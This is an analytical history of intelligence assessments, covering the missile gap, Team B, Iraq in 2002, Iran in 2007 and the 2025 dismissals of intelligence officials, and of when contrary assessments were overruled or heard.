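From 1960 the agencies forecast what the Soviet Union would probably do. The table takes its figures for that period from the August 1960 estimate already mentioned and three CIA documents: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961). The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The numbers that became known later come from the CIA history and the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

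| Date of estimate | Main estimate of Soviet ICBMs | Dissents | Later known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959; capacity for 100 a year later and 500 two or three years after the first 10 | Army: the first missiles would have a shorter range. Joint Staff: ICBM flight tests had not begun | None in mid-1959; 4 in mid-1960 |
| August 1958 | 10 in 1959; capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | None in the conclusions on these numbers | 4 in mid-1960; 36 by 1962 |
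| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: 140 in mid-1961. Air Force: 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | CIA director: 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: 50, then 200. Air Force: 200, then 700. State Department and Joint Staff: between the CIA and the Air Force | 4 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: "no more than a few" in mid-1961. State Department: 75–125. Air Force: at least 120 | 4 in mid-1961 |
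| September 1961 | 10–25 at present; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961, 250 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961 |

The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates, but their early ones were also far too high. In February 1960 they expected 140 missiles by mid-1961, 35 times the actual number, while the Air Force expected 185, or 46 times. These estimates were much closer to each other than to the actual number, so an official who averaged them would have been almost as wrong as one who chose the highest. By August the Army and Navy had cut their estimate to 50, and by the following June to "no more than a few".

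The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes their dissents as sidelined. The agencies did print the dissents beside the majority view in documents sent to the White House, so senior officials could read them. But the majority did not adopt the lower figures, and the public did not see them.

### Why the Air Force read high and the Army and Navy low

The Air Force based its view of the Soviet missile program on what it believed Soviet leaders wanted. In August 1960 its intelligence chief wrote that they would not be content with deterring an attack and would want enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. He assumed that a government with this aim would be building missiles fast. In June 1961 he attributed the lack of evidence for such a buildup to extreme Soviet secrecy and poor intelligence coverage of the areas where missiles might be.

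The Army based its view on the searches, which had found almost nothing. In August 1960 its intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were dismissing this negative evidence as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence the more ground it has covered. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes scattered at random over the likely areas, and American intelligence had searched a fifth of those areas well enough to recognise one. The chance of finding none would be about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). If the search had covered half of the areas, the chance would be about 0.1% with ten complexes and 50% with only one. The Air Force's argument therefore had some merit while coverage was thin, but it should still have lowered its figure somewhat after each search that found nothing. Real missile bases were not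 scattered at random, since the first Soviet ICBM needed a railway, and the Soviet Union might also have hidden its bases where coverage was worst.

The services' interests may explain some of the disagreement. A Soviet lead would justify buying more of the bombers and land-based ICBMs that the Air Force operated, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Snyder's theory of interest groups predicts this pattern, but the footnotes record arguments, not motives. The Army may also have tended to estimate low. In June 1961 it doubted that the Soviet Union would soon have the 250 to 300 medium-range missiles that the majority expected, which could reach Europe but not the United States. By September the majority had proved right.

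The Air Force had earlier inferred Soviet missiles from Soviet ambitions, and it kept to this method after the evidence improved. Its dissent of September 1961, which appears in full in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives four reasons for believing that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One remains classified. Two are technical: the Soviet Union was still test-firing its first ICBM, and it could have adapted new launch pads for it. The fourth is that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Inferring missiles from Soviet behaviour in this way is close to the circular argument that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

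### What the satellite photographs settled

U-2 pilots searched for ICBM bases until 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets that day was Plesetsk, in northern Russia. According to the CIA history, if he had reached it, he would probably have photographed the only operational Soviet ICBM base.

Corona, the first American series of photographic satellites, returned its first film in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. Many of the places they had suspected had no bases. They identified three complexes under construction and a possible fourth, and two of the four were in places they had not suspected.

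The photographs also gave evidence about the next year or two. At Yur'ya, northeast of Moscow, the Soviet Union was building eight launchers in pairs. Work had begun in autumn 1959, and the analysts did not expect it to finish until early 1962. If a complex took about two years to build, hundreds of launchers could be ready in 1962 only if their construction sites were already visible in 1961.

Besides satellites, the West had a new source in Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer who was spying for it. In the spring of 1961 he reported that Khrushchev's claims about ICBMs were a bluff, but that the situation would be different in two or three years.

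Even with the new evidence, the agencies could not confirm that Plesetsk had launchers, and their range of 10 to 25 allowed for bases they might have missed. Although the photographs had shown that Moscow did not yet have several hundred ICBMs, the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted that many as soon as practicable, which the photographs could not confirm or disprove.

The Soviet medium-range missile threat turned out to be as large as the agencies had thought. The CIA's September estimate reports about 50 missile sites, with some 200 launch pads, between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. West European governments had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles, even though the ICBM gap did not exist.

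### The case for the estimators

The analysts acknowledged gaps in their data. In an annex on method, the CIA (1961) explained that bomber estimates rested mainly on good information about production and military units, while missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on insights from Soviet military thinking. Missiles were harder to observe because they could stay in a forest, while bombers had to fly and needed long runways.

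The indirect evidence also gave analysts reason to expect the Soviet Union to deploy its ICBM. By June 1961 it had carried out about 35 generally successful ICBM launches, and a single efficient factory could have produced 200 to 300 missiles. But the missile was about twice the size of its American counterparts and used fuel that crews could not store on board, which made it very hard to handle in the field. Soviet leaders deployed only four launchers for it and waited for a better model. The analysts knew that the missile was cumbersome, but they did not guess that Moscow would skip it almost entirely.

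Khrushchev also worked hard to mislead the analysts. In February 1959 he said the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ballistic missiles, and that November he said one factory had made 250 in a year. The analysts had some reason to take such statements seriously. They had noted in December 1957 that earlier Soviet announcements of this type generally reflected real achievements. Penkovskiy explained that the aim was to make Western governments plan as if Soviet strength were already enormous. The bluff succeeded in that respect, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles.

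The majority also did not simply choose the worst case. In February 1960 the agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, and all thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 by then.

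This defence is weaker for June 1961. The analysts had still not positively identified any ICBM base away from the test range. They wrote that the Soviet Union might be hiding its bases or might have built very few, and that they could not be sure which. Given that uncertainty, their range should have started close to zero, but they gave 50 to 100 launchers, which makes sense only if the Soviet Union was hiding bases. They said they based the range largely on their sense of the programme's tempo and a judgement about how much they were likely to have missed.

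### Eisenhower, Kennedy and McNamara

Eisenhower doubted both gaps. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being one too. He could not publish the photographs behind his doubts, because the U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace. Moscow knew about the flights, since Soviet radar had tracked the planes from the start, but a public admission would have embarrassed Khrushchev and put pressure on him to stop them. The loss of Powers's plane made the flights public but also ended them, with much of the Soviet Union still unsearched.

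The declassified files show that Eisenhower's own intelligence agencies disagreed with him about the missile gap, which accounts of it often leave out. If he had published their estimate of February 1960, Americans would have read that the Soviet Union would probably have at least 140 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The United States had 18 operational Atlas missiles in 1960. He had no formal finding to declassify in support of his doubts about the gap, which rested on his own reading of the evidence and, at most, on the lower Army and Navy figures.

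The Eisenhower administration had lost some credibility. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that the new estimates reflected what the Soviet Union probably would build, rather than what it could build. The change was sensible, but critics accused the administration of lowering the numbers to save money.

John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in the Senate in 1958, and during the 1960 presidential campaign he cited it as evidence that the Republicans had let the country fall behind. When Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed him that July, Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. A fuller answer might not have changed Kennedy's mind, since the estimate that the agencies approved days later recorded Dulles's own view that the Soviets would have 150 missiles by mid-1961. Kennedy's claim was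 false, but for 1961 at least it was in line with the CIA's estimate, which suggests that any threat inflation began inside the secret estimates.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, spent part of his first weeks in office examining the evidence for a missile gap. On 6 February 1961 he told reporters at a background briefing that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. Newspapers reported this the next day. The White House replied that its review was unfinished, and Kennedy said it was too early to judge.

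McNamara then pressed the agencies to look again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's memo *NIE 11-8-61* (24 March 1961) records his "extreme interest" in a re-examination of all the evidence on Soviet missiles that would give the narrowest range the data could reasonably support. In May the CIA cut its estimate for mid-1961 from 150 to a range of 50 to 100. The formal estimate came close to McNamara's view only in September, more than seven months after he had shared that view with reporters.

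In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead, but did not publish the photographs. Eisenhower could have done something similar, but he would have had to overrule his own agencies.

*Are you really in a race?* argues that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and that his immediate response included the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October. But Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have been the reason for it, though it may still have worsened relations.

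### How Daniel Ellsberg learned the number

Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, first worked at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1958. RAND was a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and nearly everyone there was trying to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. *Are you really in a race?*, drawing on his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, reports that he worked seventy-hour weeks that summer, reading secret studies late into the night. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it.

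In 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about 40. He wrote that this invalidated virtually all the classified studies he had read and worked on for years. He also concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years after its first test, when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, but had not. In his view, this "virtually demolished" the premise that Moscow was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

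Ellsberg attributed the figure of four to the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961, and both the essay and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeat this. The figure is correct, but the declassified estimates do not support the attribution. The agencies estimated 50 to 100 launchers in June and 10 to 25 in September, when they thought Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers or might have four or more. Some passages of the September text remain classified, and Ellsberg may have heard the lower figure in a briefing. He may also have combined what he learned in 1961 with what the agencies established later.

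His conclusion about Soviet aims is harder to accept in full. A government bent on conquest would probably have tried harder to exploit those years, so the small force is some evidence against the Air Force's view. But Moscow also had a practical reason to wait, because its first missile was hard to deploy and a replacement was already in development. By 1962 the Soviets had 36 launchers.

### Missile programmes after the gap

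The American build-up continued after September 1961. Kennedy had asked Congress that March for more Polaris submarines and to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 Titan II missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. In an article for the Warfare History Network, Gresham writes that the head of Strategic Air Command was pressing for about 10,000 Minutemen, and that McNamara, who wanted to match the Soviet force, had to rely on inflated estimates of its strength.

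*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of the gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. The files cannot confirm this, because they show who received which estimate and when, but not what Eisenhower, Kennedy or Congress would have done with a correct one. Five years is probably too long for development, since the Atlas had its first test flight in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report.

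The fear of a gap more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States built, and how fast, but Kennedy had other reasons to build them. Missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on runways, which was valuable however many missiles the Soviet Union had. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies also still forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. They said they could not give a figure for later years, but thought the Soviet Union could feasibly add 100 or possibly 150 a year from about 1963.

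In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He was in a better position to know than almost anyone, but he was also explaining, six years later, his own decision to buy so many missiles.

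## When contrary assessments were overruled, buried or heard

The Army and Navy's lower figures for Soviet missiles reached the White House and changed little. That episode alone can't show why, because secrecy, rivalry between the services and a presidential campaign all surrounded it. Other disputes about foreign threats help to narrow the explanation down. Five conditions seem likely to matter:

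1. Leaders had already committed themselves in public.
2. The contrary evidence was secret.
3. The assessors gained from a large threat, or depended on their readers for their jobs.
4. Someone read missing evidence as a sign of concealment.
5. The dissent sat in a footnote, or officials cut it from the public version.

The first condition is close to Rovner's theory of why leaders pressure analysts. A condition that explains why contrary assessments fail should usually be present when they fail and absent when they succeed. The comparison therefore needs a case where a contrary assessment succeeded, and some underestimates, where the reassuring assessment was wrong.

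### A bomb project without a rival

According to The New York Review of Books, the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb had good reasons to fear a German one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the Allies had evidence of German interest in heavy water, which some reactors use. Arjun Makhijani cites an official report from August 1943 suggesting that Germany might get a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. Hitler had turned down a crash programme a year earlier. According to *Are you really in a race?*, his armaments minister and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons.

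By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, asked to leave. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying he had stayed until then because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that it accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was his worry about his wife in Poland. Ellsberg writes that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he talked, but Rotblat describes the dossier instead.

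Officials accepted the evidence about Germany but found other reasons to continue. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Many of Rotblat's colleagues told him they were staying to see whether their calculations were right, and others said the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the project.

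Secrecy doesn't explain much of this. Pablo, a reader who commented on the essay, points out that Rotblat acted on information available to every scientist at Los Alamos. The order to keep quiet hid only that one of them had acted on it. Public commitment explains even less, because the public didn't know the project existed. But the government had committed money, buildings and careers, and the project had acquired new purposes by the time the original one disappeared.

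Haydn Belfield, who wrote the essay, observed in a reply to another reader that accurate information arrived in 1944 and 1961, but neither build-up stopped. A contrary assessment may have its best chance of influencing a programme before it begins. Evidence in 1942 that Germany had decided against a bomb might have changed the scale of the American project, but by late 1944 the factories were already running.

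### What missing evidence can prove

Soon after the missile gap, American estimates of Soviet forces went from too high to too low. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union was not trying to build a nuclear force as large as America's. Around 1970 the Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 ICBMs. American intelligence agencies had also forecast in 1964 that the Soviet air force would cut its medium bombers and tankers from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 in 1976.

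The figures for bombers come from Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which a panel of outside critics wrote for the government. William Colby, the CIA director until January 1976, had refused to allow such a review. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a retrospective written ten years later, places the episode in a long dispute over whether nuclear weapons had permanently changed the nature of war.

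The panel had to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates allowed. Capable people can make a good case for many false claims. The panel's members came from a pool of experts known to take "a more somber view" of the threat, and they had twelve weeks at most. Nobody appointed a second outside panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming, so it is hard to tell how much the result depended on the evidence and how much on the choice of members.

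Team B's treatment of submarines shows the difficulty. American missile submarines were safe only if the Soviet navy couldn't find them in the open ocean. Navies normally find submarines by sound, but Soviet sonar was poor. Since the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had invested heavily in other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its magnetic field. The agencies knew about this research and still thought it had little chance of succeeding within ten years. Team B noted the large investment and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed systems that American intelligence had not recognised.

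Finding nothing should have lowered the estimate, as in the search for Soviet missile bases. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that a working system was in service, and intelligence officers had a 50% chance of spotting such a system, finding nothing would lower the chance to 11%. Heavy Soviet spending is a good reason to start higher, say at 40%, but finding nothing would still lower that to 25%. If a system would be completely invisible, finding nothing leaves the chance unchanged. Finding nothing can raise the chance only if a country that has the system is more likely to leave no trace than a country that doesn't, and Team B gave no reason to think so.

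Team B had a better argument against the agencies' confidence. American scientists understood these technologies poorly, so a firm ten-year forecast was rash, and Team B sensibly asked for a review by neutral experts. It may also have been right that some systems were in use. GeoGarage (2017) describes a wake detector that the Soviet navy fitted to its attack submarines. But American intelligence judged in a 1974 report, quoted in the same article, that such methods were unlikely to find submarines at long range, and only long-range detection would have threatened the American fleet.

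The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article, concluded after the files became public that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B also influenced the wider argument that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even a theoretical first-strike ability would probably not have helped the Soviet Union politically, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain.

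Team B still has defenders. The introduction to a reprint of its report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and particularly praises its warning about "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does. Mirror-imaging is a real fault and may have contributed to the underestimates of the 1960s, but a panel can identify a fault correctly and still overcorrect for it.

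Team B, which critics often cite as a case of hawks overriding sober analysts, was also a dissent from the official view. The government invited it, gave it secret data and let it report at length. Public commitment can't easily explain that, since the Ford administration was negotiating arms limits with Moscow and had little reason to want a higher estimate of the Soviet threat. Team B even suspected the agencies of playing down the Soviet build-up for the sake of those negotiations, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered them to. In 1977 the U.S. intelligence community instead set out two general lines of argument about Soviet objectives and did not require agencies to choose between them. That probably served readers better than a compromise would have, since there was little hard evidence.

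Suspicion of concealment is sometimes correct. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials were suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but they learned the programme's real scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Belfield writes that Soviet leaders, meanwhile, wrongly assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty, although President Nixon had ended the American programme and destroyed the weapons. Belfield adds that many Soviet officials had a stake in the Soviet programme's growth and influenced how the leadership saw the threat.

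Western agencies also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that it was much larger than they had thought. Part of it enriched uranium with electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete.

When the agencies next had to judge what Iraq was hiding, in the U.S. intelligence community's *Key Judgments* (2002), they cited the discoveries after the Gulf War as proof of how much it concealed. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes, but had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of them. They inferred from gaps in Iraq's records that it still had up to a few dozen hidden missiles. This was better reasoning than Team B's, because a government that has destroyed its weapons would normally want to prove it. Missing records therefore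 point towards concealment. But Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction.

### Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2007

The dispute about Iraq's nuclear programme centred on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The government's centrifuge specialists, at the Department of Energy, thought the tubes were poorly suited to this and were probably for conventional weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought artillery rockets were by far the most likely use. It cited the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and how little Iraqi buyers had done to hide their efforts. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

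The dissents were easy to find in the classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. The Energy Department's view appeared in brackets beside the majority's, and the State Department's took up two paragraphs at the end of the key judgements. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that George W. Bush received a one-page summary in early October that mentioned both departments' doubts. Less than a week later, according to National Journal (2006), Bush said in a speech that the evidence indicated Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This was the majority view, but he did not mention the dissents.

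The public saw a different document. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the classified estimate with the CIA's public version. The CIA had:

- deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned opinions into facts
- replaced the named dissents on the nuclear programme with phrases such as "most analysts assess"
- removed a box that gave the agencies' level of confidence in each judgement
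- added a reference to possible attacks on the American homeland with biological weapons

The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the shortened version misrepresented the agencies' judgements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Some of the changes made Iraq seem less dangerous, however, because the CIA also left out an estimate that Iraq had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents and a judgement that it had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

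Officials had started making the public case before the estimate existed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that had helped to expose the disagreement, senior officials in early September 2002 described the tubes as if nobody doubted their purpose. When the doubts came out, the administration tried to discredit them. Several government analysts said they were under pressure to stay silent in public.

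Publishing the full text would have corrected less than critics often suggest. The Energy Department doubted the claim about the tubes, but its technical note of 13 September, *Iraq* (2002), said that the other signs taken together did indicate an intention to revive Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Only the State Department's bureau found the nuclear case inadequate, and even it believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort. The agencies largely agreed about chemical and biological weapons, and they were wrong. A reader of the full text would have had good reason to doubt the most frightening claim, but would still have concluded that Iraq was heavily armed.

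In October 2007 President George W. Bush warned that a nuclear-armed Iran could lead to a third world war. In early December US intelligence agencies published an estimate finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

Several of the five conditions were present. Bush had taken a strong public position, the evidence was secret, and the analysts worked for him. But the contrary finding was the first key judgement rather than a footnote, and officials published it with its confidence level despite a recent policy against releasing key judgements. Vice President Dick Cheney said the finding probably would not have stayed secret for long anyway.

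The agencies also had positive evidence that Iran had halted its programme, which is easier to defend than a conclusion based on a failed search. The alarming part was in the footnote, which defined "nuclear weapons programme" as weapons design and secret enrichment, excluding the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian and was still expanding. Enriching uranium is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, so critics had some reason to complain that the headline was too reassuring.

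Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2007 are the closest pair among these cases, since they involved the same president, the same type of document and a similar subject. Publication is the most obvious difference, but there were others. By 2007, the Iraq error had made analysts more careful and had made reporters and legislators much less willing to accept alarming claims. Democrats controlled Congress, and the United States was already fighting two wars.

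### The removals of 2025

In 2025 the heads of two intelligence bodies lost their posts after their analysts contradicted President Trump. The first dispute was about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Trump wanted to deport its alleged members under the Alien Enemies Act, which applies when a foreign country is at war with the United States or invading it. The act would therefore apply only if the Venezuelan government was directing the gang.

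According to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, the White House asked for an assessment in late January. In late February the National Intelligence Council, which produces the government's joint estimates, reported that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act anyway on 15 March. Five days later The New York Times reported the council's finding. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), then told the council to "rethink" its view. In another email, which Savage, Barnes and Haberman describe, he asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

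The council's analysts added some nuance but kept their conclusion in the final memo of 7 April. The FBI partly dissented. Based largely on interviews with detained migrants, it believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. The other agencies thought the detainees had motives for saying this. The Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* describes an FBI memo from January that made a similar case, so the administration had some support among its own analysts.

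The government released a redacted copy of the council's memo on 5 May after a public records request, and NPR (2025) reported that it contradicted Trump's claims. About a week later Gabbard removed Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, and Maria Langan-Riekhof, his deputy. Her office told AP that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. WORLD's *Gabbard fires top intel officials after accusing them of politicizing work* reported that her deputy chief of staff, Alexa Henning, said they had politicised intelligence and were holdovers from the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* cited officials who said whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda.

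New administrations often replace senior officials, and it is normal to ask analysts to look at a question again. CSIS suggests that Kent's first request may have been innocent, because new interviews with migrants had become available since February. But it finds the accusations against Collins and Langan-Riekhof "extremely difficult to believe". Kent's stated concern about how opponents might use the memo is also hard to reconcile with a request prompted only by new evidence.

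The second dispute followed American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June. Trump said the strikes had completely destroyed the sites. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months, according to AP's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of damage from Iran strikes*. In August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, removed Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse as the agency's head. Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) reports that officials attributed the decision to a "loss of confidence", but Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025) notes that the Pentagon gave no official explanation.

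The link between the assessment and Kruse's dismissal is plausible but unproven. He may have been removed as part of a wider purge. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth removed the chief of the Navy Reserve and the head of Naval Special Warfare Command at the same time, and neither job involves judging bomb damage in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the later removal of the Army's chief of staff, also without a stated reason, as the latest in a series.

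In the Venezuelan case, the president claimed a greater threat than the analysts did. In the Iranian case, the analysts described the greater threat, judging that the programme had lost a few months when the president said it no longer existed. The Iranian dispute resembles the pressure to undercount enemy troops in Vietnam. A president who has committed himself to a claim may object to any contradiction, whether it makes the threat larger or smaller.

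The Venezuelan memo also shows that analysts whose jobs depend on their readers can refuse to change a finding. The effect of the removals on later work is harder to observe, because assessments that analysts decide not to write are never published. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who also worked in Trump's White House, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that dismissals and revoked clearances are teaching analysts to keep quiet. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) discusses a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising their objectivity, but the survey doesn't show that any particular estimate has changed.

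There are also fewer people to write such estimates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that about 20 of the council's staff had been pushed out or chosen to leave by June 2026, including senior officers who analysed Russia, China and Europe. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that there were mass firings. He said that 45 or 50 career officers were returning from Gabbard's former office to their home agencies, and he welcomed a smaller organisation. Even some critics of the cuts agree that the office is too large. Congress may also be seeing less of the analysis that is still produced. In November, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that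 intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and sometimes stopped.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes the missile gap as well. In the three underestimates at the bottom, the reassuring assessment prevailed and was wrong.

| Case | Fate of the assessment | Public commitment | Secret evidence | Assessors' stake | Gaps read as concealment | Dissent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
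| German bomb, 1944 | Accepted, but work continued | No | Yes | Some careers | No | Yes |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Low figures rejected until 1961 | Kennedy only | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the public |
| Team B, 1976 | Calmer estimate challenged | No | Yes | Panel chosen for its views | Yes | No |
| Iraq, 2002 | Overridden | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | From the public |
| Iran, 2007 | Published and influential | Yes | Until release | Jobs | No | No |
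| Venezuela, 2025 | Finding survived; two officials removed | Yes | Until leak | Jobs | No | No |
| Damage in Iran, 2025 | Rejected; agency head removed | Yes | Until leak | Jobs | No | No |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1960s | Underestimate | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Soviet biological weapons | Underestimate | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Iraqi nuclear work before 1991 | Underestimate | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |

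The evidence best supports the explanation that dissent was hidden from the public, mainly because of the contrast between 2002 and 2007. Both cases from 2025 show that leaders may not accept a published finding, but publication lets other people use it. Journalists and lawyers challenging the deportations could use the Venezuelan memo, whatever happened to the officials behind it.

Public commitment seems to explain anger at analysts better than it explains whether their findings are heard. It was present in 2002 and 2025, but also in 2007, when the contrary finding changed the debate. Every case began in secrecy, so secrecy can't explain why some findings were heard and others weren't. The cases differed in whether someone released or leaked the evidence. The assessors' stake is also a poor guide. The Army and Navy had budgets to protect when they gave the better missile estimates, and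 the council's analysts had jobs to lose when they stood by their memo.

When analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, their reasoning may be weak, but their conclusion can still be true. Analysts reasoned this way in three cases where the threat was exaggerated, while too little suspicion probably contributed to the underestimates of Soviet biological weapons and Iraqi nuclear work. Analysts can guard against both errors by stating in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong. The Venezuelan memo did this by listing signs that would change its drafters' minds, such as weapons transfers to the gang.

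Ten cases are too few to test five conditions properly. A condition that has no influence but is present in 70% of disputes about foreign threats would still appear in all of five chosen cases about 17% of the time. With five such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one appears in all five cases is about 60%. Anyone who looks for a common factor in a handful of episodes will therefore often find one that had no influence.

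Relying on famous cases also distorts the picture. Suppose that in 100 disputes, leaders heed the contrary assessment 80 times and override it 20 times. If historians write about half of the overridden assessments but only one in forty of the heeded ones, the well-known cases will consist of ten overridden assessments and two heeded ones. A reader would conclude that leaders override contrary assessments 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Dissenters who were wrong, such as the Joint Staff officer who doubted in 1957 that Soviet ICBM tests had begun, are also easy to forget.

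A reader objected that Belfield's essay dwelt on two mistaken races and only briefly mentioned errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it needed four. Belfield replied that he had not set out to show which mistake is more common. He wanted to give people, especially AI researchers who know little history, a memorable example of what can happen, so that they would check whether they were really in a race.

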